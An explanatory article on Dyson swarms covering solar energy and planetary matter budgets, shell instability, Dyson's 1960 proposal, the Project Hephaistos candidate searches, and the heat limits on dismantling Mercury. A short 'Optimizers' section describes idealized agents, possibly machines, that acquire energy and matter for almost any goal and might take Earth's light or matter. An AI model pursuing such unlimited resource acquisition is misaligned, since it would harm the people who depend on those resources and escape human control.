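# Dyson swarms, the dismantling of planets, and when Earth's sunlight or matter would be taken

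## The solar system's energy and matter, and what a Dyson swarm is

A Dyson swarm is a very large number of separate solar collectors orbiting the Sun, which together catch a sizeable share of its light. A collector may be a mirror, a solar panel or a heat engine. The physicist Freeman Dyson proposed the idea in 1960, and nobody has begun to build one. Most designs call for taking apart a planet, usually Mercury, or many asteroids for material. Work on Dyson swarms is exploratory engineering, which examines what known physics would allow without predicting whether or when anyone will build one.

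Earth depends on the same sunlight a swarm would collect and is made of the same rock and metal its builder would use. A swarm could shade the planet or heat it, and a builder that kept wanting material might eventually dismantle it too. How soon this would happen depends largely on the builder's goals, but also on a few physical quantities, most of which can be estimated with simple calculations.

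### Sunlight

The Sun radiates about 3.828 × 10^26 watts, which is called the solar luminosity. This is the conventional value from the International Astronomical Union's *Resolution B3 on recommended nominal conversion constants* (2015), which also gives the intensity of sunlight at Earth's distance as 1,361 watts per square metre. That distance, about 150 million kilometres, is one astronomical unit (AU).

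Earth's share follows from geometry. Picture a sphere of radius 1 AU with the Sun at its centre. All the Sun's light crosses that sphere, and Earth blocks a disc of it. With r for Earth's radius and d for its distance from the Sun, the share is

πr² / 4πd² = (r/2d)² = (6,378 km / 299,200,000 km)² ≈ 4.5 × 10^-10

or one part in 2.2 billion. Multiplied by the solar luminosity, this comes to about 1.7 × 10^17 W. Everything else, apart from the little that falls on other planets and on dust, leaves the solar system unused.

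Humanity's energy use is small even compared with the sunlight Earth receives. The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026) puts the world's total energy supply in 2025 at just over 600 exajoules (an exajoule is 10^18 joules), an average of about 1.9 × 10^13 W. Earth receives that much energy from the Sun in just under an hour, and the Sun emits it in less than two millionths of a second. Smith (2021), in *Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere*, calculated that 13,500 square kilometres of collectors at 1 AU would have met human energy demand in 2019 if they wasted nothing. That is the area of a square about 116 km on a side, so the present economy does not need a swarm.

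The case for a Dyson swarm rests on growth. Energy use would have to double about 44 times to go from the present human level to the whole output of the Sun. After the first 13 doublings, it would equal all the sunlight that reaches Earth. World energy demand has grown six-fold in the past 75 years, according to the Energy Institute, or one doubling about every 29 years. At that pace, the 44 doublings would take about thirteen centuries. This is not a forecast (demand grew by only 1.7% in 2025). The total depends heavily on the doubling time, which is how long an industry takes to double in size. An industry of machines that build more such machines might have a far shorter doubling time.

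Covering fraction measures the size of a swarm. It is the share of a Sun-centred sphere that the collectors cover, and so the share of sunlight they intercept. Earth's covering fraction is the 4.5 × 10^-10 given above. A swarm that covered 1% would intercept 3.8 × 10^24 W, about 22 million times the solar power that Earth receives.

### Matter

The Sun holds over 99.8% of the solar system's matter, according to HyperPhysics' *Sun*, a page of an online physics reference. The planetary masses in HyperPhysics' *Planetary Data* add up to about 447 Earths, and Jupiter accounts for 318. But Jupiter and Saturn are mostly hydrogen and helium, which are poor materials for solar panels. Smith rules out all four outer planets as building sites because they have no solid surface, have little rock or metal for their size, and lie too far from the Sun.

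That leaves Mercury, Venus, Earth and Mars, which together have just under twice Earth's mass. So Earth, which gets less than a billionth of the Sun's light, holds about half the matter in the rocky planets.

### Swarm, shell and statite

Dyson never proposed a solid shell around the Sun, although many people picture a Dyson sphere that way. When readers took him to mean one, he called it "mechanically impossible". Wright (2020), a review of the subject, explains why such a shell would fail.

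First, the shell drifts. A star anywhere inside a uniform hollow sphere exerts no net pull on it, because the greater amount of shell on the far side exactly offsets the stronger pull on the near side. The pressure of the star's light cancels as well. So nothing keeps the shell centred, and a planet's gravity can start it moving until it hits the Sun. Thrusters could hold it in place for a while, but Wright roughly estimates that a shell with Jupiter's mass, resisting the pull of a planet of the same mass 1 AU away, would use itself up as propellant within a few centuries, even with the Sun's full output powering the thrusters. McInnes (2025), in *Ringworlds and Dyson spheres can be stable*, found an exception when the shell encloses the smaller of two bodies that orbit each other, but this doesn't apply to the Sun because it has no heavier companion.

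The shell would also buckle. Its parts do not orbit, so the Sun's gravity pulls them all inward and only the stiffness of the material holds them up, as in a dome. A shell 10 metres thick would need to be about a billion times stiffer than carbyne, a form of carbon that is the strongest known material. Wright calculates that even a shell 100 km thick and a tenth as dense as water would buckle under its own gravity, because it would weigh 1.4 times as much as the Sun.

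Separate collectors avoid both problems. Each one follows its own orbit, and its sideways motion keeps it from falling into the Sun, just as Earth's does. Smith adds that the first collectors work while the rest are still being built, so their power can go into making more. Losing a few to an asteroid hardly matters. However, collectors can collide with each other, since orbits tilted at different angles cross.

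A statite avoids orbits altogether. The name, which the physicist Robert Forward made from "static" and "satellite", refers to a collector that hangs still while light pressure holds it up. Light carries momentum and pushes on whatever it hits. On a mirror facing the Sun at distance r, the push on each square metre is 2L/(4πr²c), where L is the solar luminosity and c the speed of light. The Sun's gravity pulls the same square metre inward with a force GMm/r², where G is the gravitational constant, M the Sun's mass and m the mass of that square metre. Set the two equal and the distance drops out:

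m = L / (2πGMc) ≈ 1.5 grams

A perfect mirror of that weight per square metre will hover anywhere in the solar system. A black surface gets only half the push because it absorbs light instead of reflecting it, so its limit is about 0.8 grams per square metre, which Wright compares to the thinnest gold leaf. Office paper weighs about 80 grams per square metre. A bare reflector could still be light enough. McInnes (2026), in *Stellar engines and Dyson bubbles can be stable*, cites 15 nanometres as a thickness at which aluminium film still reflects. Film that thin weighs about 0.04 grams per square metre, which leaves most of the allowance for a frame and equipment.

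Keeping a statite in place is harder, because the Sun's light pressure and gravity weaken at the same rate with distance. After a nudge, nothing brings the statite back, and it drifts. McInnes finds that the balance is unstable near the Sun, where the Sun is too large to treat as a point of light. A dense cloud of statites is more stable because the inner ones dim the light reaching those farther out, so a statite that drifts outward gets less push and falls back. Collectors in orbit can be stable without this shading, provided light pressure is not too strong relative to their weight.

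The amount of matter a complete swarm needs then depends mostly on its thickness. A sphere of radius 1 AU has an area of 2.8 × 10^23 square metres. Covering it at the mirror statite's 1.5 grams per square metre takes about 4 × 10^20 kg, or roughly a thousandth of Mercury's mass. Wright's reference case, with components a few metres thick, takes all of Jupiter, which is more than four million times as much matter. Whether a swarm needs a certain planet depends on where its design falls in that range. Moving the collectors closer to the Sun also reduces the matter needed, because at half the distance the same covering fraction takes a quarter of the area.

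### The energy to take a planet apart

Before a planet can become collectors, somebody has to lift its material against its own gravity. The least energy that would pull all of it apart is its binding energy. To calculate it, imagine peeling the planet like an onion, from the outside in, and carrying each layer far away. Removing a thin layer of mass dm at radius r takes Gm dm/r, where m is the mass still underneath. In a planet of uniform density with total mass M and radius R, m is M(r/R)³. Adding up the layers from the centre to the surface gives

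U = (3/5) GM²/R

For Earth, with a mass of 5.97 × 10^24 kg and a mean radius of 6,371 km, U is 2.2 × 10^32 joules. The true value is about a tenth higher because Earth's core is denser than its outer layers. This is nearly seven days of the Sun's entire output, so a complete swarm could in principle collect the energy in a week. Collecting it from only the sunlight that falls on Earth would take about 41 million years. Mercury's binding energy is less than a hundredth of Earth's, which is one reason most proposals start there.

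The formula gives a minimum. Real machinery would waste some energy, and moving the material to a new orbit around the Sun costs extra.

### Waste heat

Nearly all the energy that a swarm collects ends up as heat, even if it first runs factories or computers. Storage can't absorb the energy for long. Wright points out that the Sun puts out enough energy in under a thousand years to pull Jupiter apart and throw the pieces out of the solar system, so even a project on that scale would soon stop absorbing power. The swarm can get rid of its heat only by radiating it into space.

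The Stefan-Boltzmann law fixes how fast. A perfectly black surface at absolute temperature T radiates σT⁴ watts per square metre, where σ is 5.67 × 10^-8 and T is in kelvins, counted from absolute zero. At twice the temperature it radiates sixteen times as much. Take a complete swarm at 1 AU that absorbs all the Sun's light and sheds the heat from its outer side. Each square metre must get rid of 1,361 W, so

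T = (1,361 / 5.67 × 10^-8)^(1/4) ≈ 394 K

or about 120 °C. From outside, such a swarm would shine with the full power of the Sun, but as infrared.

Because radiated heat rises with the fourth power of temperature, a radiator built to run hot can shed much more heat with a modest rise in temperature. This helps less on a planet with industry on its surface, where the ground would have to warm from 300 K (a warm day on Earth) to 600 K (about the melting point of lead) to shed sixteen times as much heat. Heat may therefore limit how fast anyone can take a planet apart, even with energy to spare.

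### Optimizers

One explanation for why anyone would want so much power uses an idealized agent, the optimizer, which picks whatever actions best serve a fixed goal. The optimizer could be a machine, a company or a whole civilization, and its goal could be anything.

For almost any open-ended goal, an optimizer has a use for energy and matter, because every way of acting on the world takes both. An optimizer trying to prove as many theorems as possible could always use more power to run more computers, because there is always another theorem to prove. Even one that only wants to keep a particular vase from ever breaking could use more guards, more spare parts and a better watch for asteroids, since each would slightly lower a risk that never quite reaches zero. The exceptions are goals that an agent can finish and then drop, such as boiling a kettle once without caring to make extra sure,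 and goals that themselves count against taking things. An optimizer that has a use for something may still lack sufficient reason to take it, since taking it has downsides and the optimizer may care about whoever depends on it.

Computing makes a good test case because physics sets clear limits on it. By Landauer's principle, each irreversible logical operation gives off at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature of the computer. Wright applies this to a complete sphere at 1 AU and gets about 10^47 operations per second. More matter is still useful after the sphere catches all the sunlight, because a colder computer gets more operations out of each joule, and running colder takes a larger radiating area. By Wright's scaling, doubling the rate of computation takes sixteen times the material. The returns diminish steeply, but an optimizer whose only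 goal is computation would still gain from adding material until the sphere was nearly as cold as the space around it.

When such an agent would take Earth's light is a separate question from when it would take Earth's matter. Collectors closer to the Sun could block Earth's light without anybody intending it, but Earth's matter would be taken only if somebody set out to dismantle the planet and had at least 2.2 × 10^32 joules available. The agent would also give up much less by sparing the light. A complete swarm that let through the light now reaching Earth would lose one part in 2.2 billion of its power, while leaving the planet intact would put half the matter of the rocky planets off limits.

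## Dyson's proposal of 1960 and the search for swarms around other stars

Dyson's proposal began as advice to astronomers on how to look for extraterrestrial intelligence. The physicists Giuseppe Cocconi and Philip Morrison had recently suggested listening for radio signals from nearby stars, which would work only if somebody was transmitting. Dyson instead proposed looking for waste heat, which even a civilization with no interest in making contact would give off. *Science* published his short report, *Search for Artificial Stellar Sources of Infrared Radiation*, in June 1960.

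### The argument from growth

Industry develops very quickly compared with the life of a star, so Dyson reasoned that any civilization astronomers detect has probably existed for millions of years. It would have had ample time to grow until it ran short of matter or energy. To estimate those limits, Dyson used our solar system as a model, taking the Sun's whole output as the energy supply and Jupiter's mass, 2 × 10^27 kg, as the matter supply.

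At the 1% annual growth Dyson assumed, a population and its industry would multiply a trillion times in about 3,000 years. They would outgrow their home planet's energy supply well before then. Human energy use, growing at 1% a year from its present level, would take about nine centuries to match all the sunlight that reaches Earth. Dyson's rate is less than half the average growth in energy demand over the past 75 years.

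Dyson then checked whether anyone could make use of a whole planet's matter. He estimated that taking Jupiter apart and rearranging it would require about 10^37 joules, as much as the Sun emits in 800 years. That is about five times Jupiter's binding energy, which leaves room for waste and for moving the pieces. Spread over a sphere at twice Earth's distance from the Sun, Jupiter's mass would come to about two tonnes per square metre, in a layer 2 to 3 metres thick. Dyson thought such a layer could be comfortably habitable and still hold all the machinery needed to use the sunlight falling on it.

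A distance of 2 AU also suits a habitat. A complete swarm at 1 AU would settle at about 120 °C, but at 2 AU each square metre would receive a quarter as much sunlight, and the temperature would be about 5 °C. An object that cool radiates mostly in the infrared, at wavelengths around 10 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre). Earth's atmosphere is transparent between 8 and 12 micrometres, so Dyson could propose a search with telescopes that already existed.

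At 2 AU the collectors would catch only sunlight that had already passed Earth's orbit, so they would not shade Earth. Heat from their inner sides would warm it, however.

These figures show only that growth could go this far. Dyson expected that, barring accidents, any intelligent species would surround its star within a few thousand years of starting to industrialize. A slower pace hardly affects the argument, since even at 0.1% a year the same growth would take about 28,000 years, which is very short compared with the life of a star. But the argument fails if growth stops, and Dyson gave no strong reason why it couldn't. He also didn't offer a forecast for humanity, writing, "I do not argue that this is what will happen in our system."

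The calculation also counts Jupiter's hydrogen and helium as building material. In *Dyson Sphere FAQ*, Sandberg estimates that only about 3% of the planet's mass would be usable. Spread over the same sphere, that is roughly 50 kg per square metre, far too little for Dyson's thick habitable layer but plenty for thin collectors. A builder could in principle fuse the hydrogen and helium into heavier elements, but Sandberg asks why anyone able to do that on such a scale would still bother with a swarm.

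### Stapledon and the name

Dyson took the idea from *Star Maker*, a 1937 novel by the British writer and philosopher Olaf Stapledon. In a passage that Sandberg quotes, builders surround stars with concentric rings of artificial worlds, and some of the outer rings hold thousands of globes. Sandberg thinks Stapledon may have drawn on the scientist J. D. Bernal, who imagined hollow space colonies ten miles across and wrote of turning stars into "efficient heat engines".

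The misunderstanding about a solid shell came partly from Dyson's own wording. His report described a "shell" and an "artificial biosphere", and he specified a "loose collection or swarm of objects traveling on independent orbits" only in his reply to readers' letters. In an interview recorded for Web of Stories in 1998, he blamed science fiction writers for the rigid version and said he did not altogether approve of the name "Dyson sphere". Ten years later he called the whole idea "a little joke", according to Centauri Dreams' *The Dyson Sphere Search* (2022).

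### Spinning a planet apart

The 1960 report gave the energy needed to dismantle Jupiter but no method. In "The Search for Extraterrestrial Technology", a 1966 chapter in a volume honouring the physicist Hans Bethe, Dyson proposed spinning the planet faster and faster until material flies off its equator.

Freitas describes the design in *Xenology* (1979). The builders wrap the planet in a net of conducting cables along its lines of latitude. A weak current through the cables, on the order of microamperes per square centimetre, turns the planet into a large electromagnet. Electrical generators in orbit produce an opposing magnetic field, which pushes on the planet's field as they pass and makes the planet spin slightly faster. Each generator loses some orbital momentum in the process, so the builders need a continuous stream of them. Freitas adds that a civilization with fusion power could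 get the same result from rockets fixed along the equator and firing sideways.

If a planet of Earth's size rotated once every 100 minutes or so, objects at its equator would weigh nothing, because they would be moving at orbital speed. At that point, in Dyson's words, "the equator is just ready to take off into space." With any further spin, the planet sheds material for as long as the generators keep running.

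Freitas puts the energy needed to bring Earth to that point at 4 × 10^30 joules. This looks ten times too low. Earth's moment of inertia, which measures how hard it is to spin, is about 8.0 × 10^37 kg m², so its energy at one turn every 6,000 seconds would be

½Iω² = ½ × (8.0 × 10^37) × (2π / 6,000)² ≈ 4.4 × 10^31 joules

or what the Sun emits in about 32 hours. That is only a fifth of Earth's binding energy, and the generators would have to supply the rest as the planet came apart.

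Spinning up a planet like Jupiter this way would take tens of thousands of years, according to Armagh Planetarium's *Whatever Happened to Dyson Spheres*. Earth is much smaller, but even if its spin-up took 50,000 years, the average power needed would be about 160 times all the sunlight that reaches Earth. A builder would therefore need a fair number of collectors in space before starting, though less than a ten-millionth of the Sun's light would be enough. More recent schemes are far quicker in theory, including one that would dismantle Mercury in 31 years.

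Dyson was not recommending any of this. He told the Web of Stories interviewer that he had only wanted to point out that the laws of physics allow it, and that aliens in need of material might have done it.

### Early searches

Dyson warned in his 1960 reply to letters that finding an infrared glow "would not by itself imply that extraterrestrial intelligence had been found". In the 1966 chapter, quoted by Wright, he went further and said that nobody should call an object artificial unless it looked "pathological in at least two independent modes of observation". Besides the infrared, astronomers might see a star flicker as its light came through gaps in the swarm, or pick up stray radio noise from large electrical machinery.

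Thorough searches became possible with IRAS, a satellite launched in 1983 that mapped the sky in infrared and recorded about a million sources. Dyson told BBVA OpenMind that these were young stars still surrounded by warm dust, and that the searches had failed because natural sources were so abundant. Wright's history of the field includes a 2004 study of 384 nearby Sun-like stars that found no good candidates, and a 2009 study whose four good candidates were all probably distant red giants. Other astronomers have looked for galaxies full of swarms and found no convincing case.

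### Project Hephaistos

The largest recent search for swarms around individual stars is Project Hephaistos, led from Uppsala University in Sweden. In 2024 its astronomers published a survey of about 5 million stars within 300 parsecs, or roughly 1,000 light-years. They combined visible-light measurements from the European satellite Gaia with infrared data from the ground-based survey 2MASS and NASA's WISE satellite. A partial swarm should leave its star visible but add infrared light. The team looked for stars that matched this pattern and removed those with signs of youth, since young stars often have dust around them. Seven candidates remained, all M dwarfs, which are small, cool red stars.

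Dust was still a possible explanation, because collisions between planets or moons can surround an older star with debris. In the third *Project Hephaistos* paper, Korn, Suazo and colleagues (2026) re-examined the seven stars along with three similar ones. The stars looked like ordinary M dwarfs, and those with detailed spectra showed no sign of youth. But astronomers have never seen debris give off that much infrared around a mature M dwarf, so the excess had no clear explanation.

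Other astronomers suspected that the infrared came from distant galaxies almost directly behind the stars. WISE blends objects less than about 6 arcseconds apart at a wavelength of 12 micrometres, and less than about 12 arcseconds apart at 22 micrometres (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree), so a galaxy in that position can look like part of the star. The most likely sources are hot dust-obscured galaxies, whose dust hides most of their visible light and glows brightly in the infrared. Ren, Garrett and Siemion (2024), in *Background Contamination of the Project Hephaistos Dyson Spheres Candidates*, found radio sources close to three of the seven stars and argued that galaxies of this kind could probably account for the infrared from all seven.

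Two studies from July 2026 tested that suspicion. In *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates*, Ren, Garrett and colleagues (2026) checked whether the infrared was centred on each star or slightly to one side, and looked for faint neighbours in older images. They found strong evidence of contamination for two candidates and weaker evidence for three more, but no obvious sign of it for candidates D, E, F and I.

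Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026), in the fourth *Project Hephaistos* paper, then reported James Webb Space Telescope observations of candidates D and E. Each star has a galaxy about one arcsecond away. Candidate D's star supplies about 80% of the light at 5.6 micrometres but only about 2% at 15 micrometres, where the galaxy supplies the rest. A swarm warm enough to match the earlier data would sit so close to its star that even Webb could not separate the two. Wherever the astronomers could measure a star separately from its galaxy, its brightness was as expected for an ordinary star.

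The table gives distances and the covering fractions a swarm would need to explain the infrared, both from Korn and colleagues.

| Candidate | Distance (light-years) | Covering fraction | Result of follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 470 | 8% | Nearby radio source suggests a galaxy |
| B | 690 | 7% | Strong evidence of contamination |
| C | 720 | 14% | Strong evidence of contamination |
| D | 690 | 16% | Webb found a background galaxy |
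| E | 900 | 8% | Webb found a background galaxy |
| F | 860 | 17% | No obvious contamination so far |
| G | 820 | 13% | Radio telescopes found a background galaxy |
| H | 880 | 10% | Marginal evidence of contamination |
| I | 550 | 15% | No obvious contamination so far |
| J | 940 | 6% | Marginal evidence of contamination |

Candidates F and I have not been explained, but that counts for little, since D and E had also passed the archival checks.

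The 2024 team expected background galaxies to be a minor problem. They estimated that about one star in 83,000 would have a suitable galaxy within 3.25 arcseconds, and applied this rate only to the 200,000 stars that WISE had detected at both 12 and 22 micrometres. That gives two or three false candidates. Zackrisson and colleagues point out that some of these stars may have been detected only because a background galaxy made them seem bright enough. Applying the rate to all 5 million stars gives about 60 false candidates.

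But 60 is too high, because many of those galaxies would also be visible at shorter wavelengths, and the team would have caught them in its other checks. The true number depends on how common faint dust-obscured galaxies are. To explain all seven original candidates, there would have to be at least one such galaxy for every two square degrees of sky. Existing surveys have found far fewer, but they counted only brighter galaxies, and fainter ones are usually much more numerous. Zackrisson and colleagues consider it entirely possible that such galaxies explain all seven candidates.

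Sharper infrared surveys would help the search. Korn told Dorminey (2026), in *NASA's Webb Telescope Rules Out Two New Dyson Sphere Candidates*, that some should begin in the 2030s.

### What the searches could have missed

Nobody has found a confirmed swarm yet. This is decent evidence against the possibility that civilizations are common near the Sun and that most of them build large, warm swarms and keep them running. It is much weaker evidence about other possibilities.

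Project Hephaistos would miss some swarms. It started from stars that Gaia can see, so it would have excluded any star hidden by a complete swarm of the kind Dyson described in 1960. A small swarm could be mistaken for ordinary dust. Zackrisson and colleagues describe the project's first limits, published in 2022, as relatively weak except for swarms with very high covering fractions. The search could also miss cold swarms, because the longest wavelength WISE measured was 22 micrometres, while a swarm at 50 K would shine most brightly near 58 micrometres.

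A swarm might also be short-lived. Collectors on crossing orbits need steering, and Centauri Dreams' *Megastructures* (2025) notes that a swarm's owners could actively manage it. If the owners died out or left, collisions might eventually break up the swarm, so astronomers would have to look during the right period to see it.

The Milky Way has at least 100 billion stars, so a survey of 5 million covers at most one in 20,000. If no technological civilization has ever arisen within 1,000 light-years of the Sun, there was nothing for the survey to find, however strong the motive to build a swarm.

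Searches around other stars cannot settle whether anyone could build a swarm around the Sun. That depends on the energy, material and machinery available here, and the searches could find nothing either because swarms are impossible or because civilizations are rare.

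## Taking Mercury apart in 31 years, and the heat that would slow it

A much-quoted timetable for building a Dyson swarm around the Sun comes from *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013), a paper on how hard it would be to send self-copying probes to every galaxy still within reach. Armstrong and Sandberg found that launching the probes would take the swarm's whole output for six hours at most. To build the swarm, they proposed dismantling Mercury, which they calculated would take 31 years and 85 days.

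The 31-year method is based on an unpublished analysis by Robert Bradbury. In July 1999 Bradbury told an internet mailing list that dismantling Mercury would take about 11 days. In a reply titled *SPACE*, Leitl (1999) called this "awfully swift" and pointed out that Mercury's surface is already very hot for machines. Heat is still the main reason to doubt the fast schedules, including the 31-year one.

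### Why Mercury

Mercury already orbits where Armstrong and Sandberg want their swarm. Sunlight there is 6.7 times as strong as at Earth, and a sphere with the radius of Mercury's orbit has only about a seventh of the area of one at 1 AU. The planet is also easy to mine. Its gravity is weak, so a kilogram needs about 9 megajoules to escape, a seventh of what it needs on Earth. Mercury has almost no air, so a mass driver (a long track of electromagnets) can throw material into space without rockets. About 70% of the planet is metal, mostly iron, and the rest is silicate rock.

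The collectors would be large, light mirrors that focus sunlight onto heat engines, perhaps with some solar cells. Armstrong and Sandberg set aside half of Mercury's mass for the mirrors and spread it over the whole sphere:

(0.5 × 3.3022 × 10^23 kg) / (4.21 × 10^22 m²) = 3.92 kg per square metre

Mercury could supply 3.92 kg of material for each square metre of mirror, enough for a sheet of iron half a millimetre thick. "Eternity in Six Hours" calls this ample, because the real mirrors would probably be film about a thousandth of a millimetre thick on a frame of stiffer struts, and so might need far less material.

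### The feedback loop

Bradbury (1999), in *SPACE*, described the basic strategy as a growing array of collectors that beam their power back down to Mercury. Mass drivers use the power to throw up more material, factories turn the material into more collectors, and the next round starts with more power. Armstrong and Sandberg put numbers on this loop with five assumptions:

- A third of the sunlight that hits a collector ends up as usable power on Mercury.
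- The builders start with one square kilometre of solar panels on the planet's surface.
- A tenth of the power goes into throwing material into space. The rest breaks chemical bonds, reprocesses material or goes to waste.
- It takes five years to turn a load of material into collectors and put them in the right orbits.
- Half of the planet's material is good enough to make collectors.

They think a major government could set up a small version of this today, with a mine on Mercury and a factory in orbit, although it would cost a lot and nobody is likely to try. The 31 years start when a fully automated version is running, and don't include the time needed to develop it. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) calls the paper a striking example of exploratory engineering, but says almost nobody does such work with explicit assumptions about what AI can do and how much of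 it there is.

### Checking the 31 years

The first turn of the loop is easy to follow by hand. Sunlight at Mercury's mean distance delivers about 9,090 watts per square metre, so the power that the first square kilometre provides for launching is

10^6 m² × 9,090 W/m² × 1/3 × 1/10 ≈ 3.0 × 10^8 W

Lifting a kilogram of rock takes 9 megajoules, so that power lifts about 34 kg every second, or 5.3 million tonnes in five years. Half of the rock is usable, enough to make about 680 square kilometres of collectors at 3.92 kg per square metre.

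If every five-year cycle multiplied the area by 680, the builders would need 5.9 cycles, or about 29 years, to go from one square kilometre to the 4.2 × 10^16 that cover the sphere. This estimate is close to the published answer but too low, because it allows five years for lifting a batch and no further time for processing it. A load lifted on the last day of a cycle still needs five years of processing.

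A stricter version has each load become collectors exactly five years after launch. If A is the area in square kilometres and t the time in years, then

dA/dt = 135 × A(t − 5)

because each square kilometre of collectors lifts enough for about 135 more per year. Nothing new arrives for the first five years. After a few uneven cycles the area settles into growing 137-fold every five years, which means it doubles about every eight and a half months.

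| Year | Collectors (km²) | Power on Mercury (W) | Share of Mercury removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 680 | 2 × 10^12 | 5 parts per trillion |
| 15 | 230,000 | 7 × 10^14 | 1 part per billion |
| 20 | 52 million | 1.6 × 10^17 | 0.2 parts per million |
| 25 | 9 billion | 2.7 × 10^19 | 30 parts per million |
| 30 | 1.3 trillion | 4 × 10^21 | 0.4% |
| 35 | 170 trillion | 5 × 10^23 | about two-thirds |

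The last of Mercury leaves a couple of months after year 35. The four-year difference from the published figure is small for a calculation like this, and most of it would disappear if each tonne of rock yielded twice as much collector. The most striking feature of the original is that most of the mass leaves in the last four years. The strict version reproduces this, with about 98% leaving in that period.

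When the planet is gone, the collectors already at work catch only about half a percent of the Sun's light. The rest of the material is still on its way through the factories, so the swarm needs another five years, or about 40 in all. Sandberg gives the same round number for a complete swarm in a later blog post, *What kinds of grand futures are there?*

Some details affect the timing much more than others, though Armstrong and Sandberg say that the details hardly matter as long as the loop works. Starting with a thousandth of the panels adds only about seven years, while cutting the power available for launching to a tenth stretches the 35 years to about 58. The processing time matters most. Mercury is gone in about 10 years if processing takes one year instead of five, and in about 62 if it takes ten. Kurzgesagt, an educational video channel, counts about 60 doublings from the first square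 kilometre to a full swarm, and concludes that the job would take a decade if collectors took a month to build. Whether automated industry could double that fast is an open question on Earth too.

The early years could also go faster. *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, an essay on the plan's engineering problems, suggests covering Mercury itself with panels before launching anything. About 1.7 × 10^17 W of sunlight falls on the planet (the essay's figure is about 26 times too low). A third of that is more power than the schedule provides until around year 19, and panels on the ground don't have to be launched or steered into orbit.

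The schedule omits a large energy requirement. Launching material off Mercury takes nine megajoules per kilogram but leaves it in nearly the same orbit around the Sun. To cover a whole sphere, the collectors need orbits tilted at every angle. Mercury orbits at 48 km/s, and tilting the orbits of a full swarm at that speed takes an average of about 1.1 gigajoules per kilogram, over a hundred times the launch energy. Armstrong and Sandberg do note that placing collectors gets harder as the swarm fills up. The builders could supply the energy, since the total is less than six days of the Sun's output and a partial swarm near Mercury's orbital plane could collect it. Light pressure could also tilt the orbits without drawing on the swarm's power, but it would need about a century to move a mirror as heavy as 3.92 kg per square metre.

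### How hot Mercury would get

Any power that reaches Mercury and does not leave with the launched rock ends up as heat. Armstrong and Sandberg worry about how to cool the planet's core during the dismantling, but say its heat might help power the work. They don't calculate what the beamed power would do to the surface.

Toward the end of their schedule, that power reaches about 10^24 W. Suppose 90% of it goes into useful work that leaves the planet and only 10% turns into heat. Mercury has a surface of 7.5 × 10^13 square metres, so the Stefan-Boltzmann law gives

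T = (10^23 / (7.5 × 10^13 × 5.67 × 10^-8))^(1/4) ≈ 12,400 K

This is more than twice as hot as the surface of the Sun. Even if 99% of the power did useful work, the ground would reach about 7,000 K. No known material stays solid at either temperature. Tantalum hafnium carbide has one of the highest known melting points, at around 4,000 K. Most of Mercury's rock and iron melts by about 2,000 K and boils at around 3,000 K.

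So the builders would have to pick a temperature that their machines could survive and work no faster than it allowed. *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* estimates how long this would take if every joule spent on lifting left another joule behind as heat. The lifting alone takes Mercury's binding energy, 1.8 × 10^30 joules, which the Sun emits in about 78 minutes. At 1,000 K the planet can radiate 4.2 × 10^18 W, and

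(1.8 × 10^30 J) / (4.2 × 10^18 W) ≈ 4.2 × 10^11 seconds ≈ 13,000 years

This estimate assumes that Mercury keeps its full surface to the end. In fact, the surface shrinks with the square of the planet's radius. The remaining work shrinks faster, with the fifth power, but the job still takes two-thirds longer than estimated. The table shows both results and a more optimistic case in which the machinery is 90% efficient and produces only a ninth of a joule of heat for each joule of lifting.

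| Surface temperature | Heat shed at full size (W) | Years, full-size surface | Years, shrinking surface | Years, shrinking surface, 90% efficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 K | 4.2 × 10^18 | 13,000 | 22,000 | 2,500 |
| 2,000 K | 6.8 × 10^19 | 840 | 1,400 | 160 |
| 3,000 K | 3.4 × 10^20 | 170 | 280 | 31 |
| 4,000 K | 1.1 × 10^21 | 53 | 88 | 10 |

Only the bottom rows of the table come near the original schedule, and in those cases the launchers would have to work on an ocean of boiling iron. The original energy budget could be worse than any of these cases, because only a tenth of the power goes to lifting. If the other nine-tenths all became heat on the planet, the full-size times would be nine times as long. The share that heats the planet depends on where the refining happens, since a factory in orbit does not heat the ground.

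At 1,000 K, with as much energy going to waste heat as to lifting, the heat limit would begin to slow the work soon after year 25, when less than a ten-thousandth of Mercury had been removed. The schedule's exponential growth is therefore plausible for most of the 31 years, but it breaks down in the last decade, when nearly all the rock is supposed to leave.

### Whether the power could reach Mercury at all

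Some critics have made a stronger objection, that sending so much power to Mercury would break the second law of thermodynamics. Mirrors and lenses cannot make sunlight more intense than it is at the Sun's surface. If they could, they would make an object hotter than the Sun without doing any work, and an engine running between the two would be a perpetual motion machine. At most, mirrors could surround Mercury with light as intense as at the Sun's surface. That would deliver about 4.7 × 10^21 W, roughly 1/200 of the power the schedule requires.

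Sandberg replied that the collectors would turn sunlight into electricity and send it as microwaves to receiving antennas on Mercury, rather than relying on mirrors to deliver the power. Each conversion wastes some energy, but the losses don't reduce the power by a factor of hundreds.

This answers the objection because a heat engine or solar cell turns part of the sunlight into work and releases the rest as heat at the collector, as the second law requires. The builder can then concentrate the work as much as the equipment allows, just as electricity from solar panels can run a laser that heats a small target far above the Sun's temperature. But microwaves don't remove the heat that remains on Mercury after the power arrives.

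The second law does rule out the proposal in *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* to boil the planet away with mirrors instead of using machinery. The essay assumes that the Sun's whole output would heat Mercury to 97,000 K, where an average iron atom moves at 6 km/s and escapes easily. But mirrors could not heat it above about 5,800 K, where an average iron atom moves at 1.5 km/s and only about one in ten thousand exceeds Mercury's escape velocity of 4.25 km/s.

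### Putting the heat somewhere else

Leitl repeated the heat objection the day after Bradbury's reply, doubting that delicate machinery would survive even a tenfold increase in the power reaching Mercury, which would raise the planet's average temperature to about 800 K. Bradbury (1999), in *Planetary Dismantlement*, answered that lasers tuned to the right colour would let receivers convert 70% to 90% of the power into electricity. The remaining heat would go into the planet first, then the departing rock, and finally radiators.

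Mercury itself can't hold much of the heat. Warming a kilogram of its material by one degree takes roughly 500 joules, so heating the whole planet by 1,500 degrees would absorb 2.5 × 10^29 joules, only about a seventh of its binding energy. Rock also conducts so slowly that heat spreads only about 25 metres in a decade, so the builders would have to pump fluid through the interior to store heat there.

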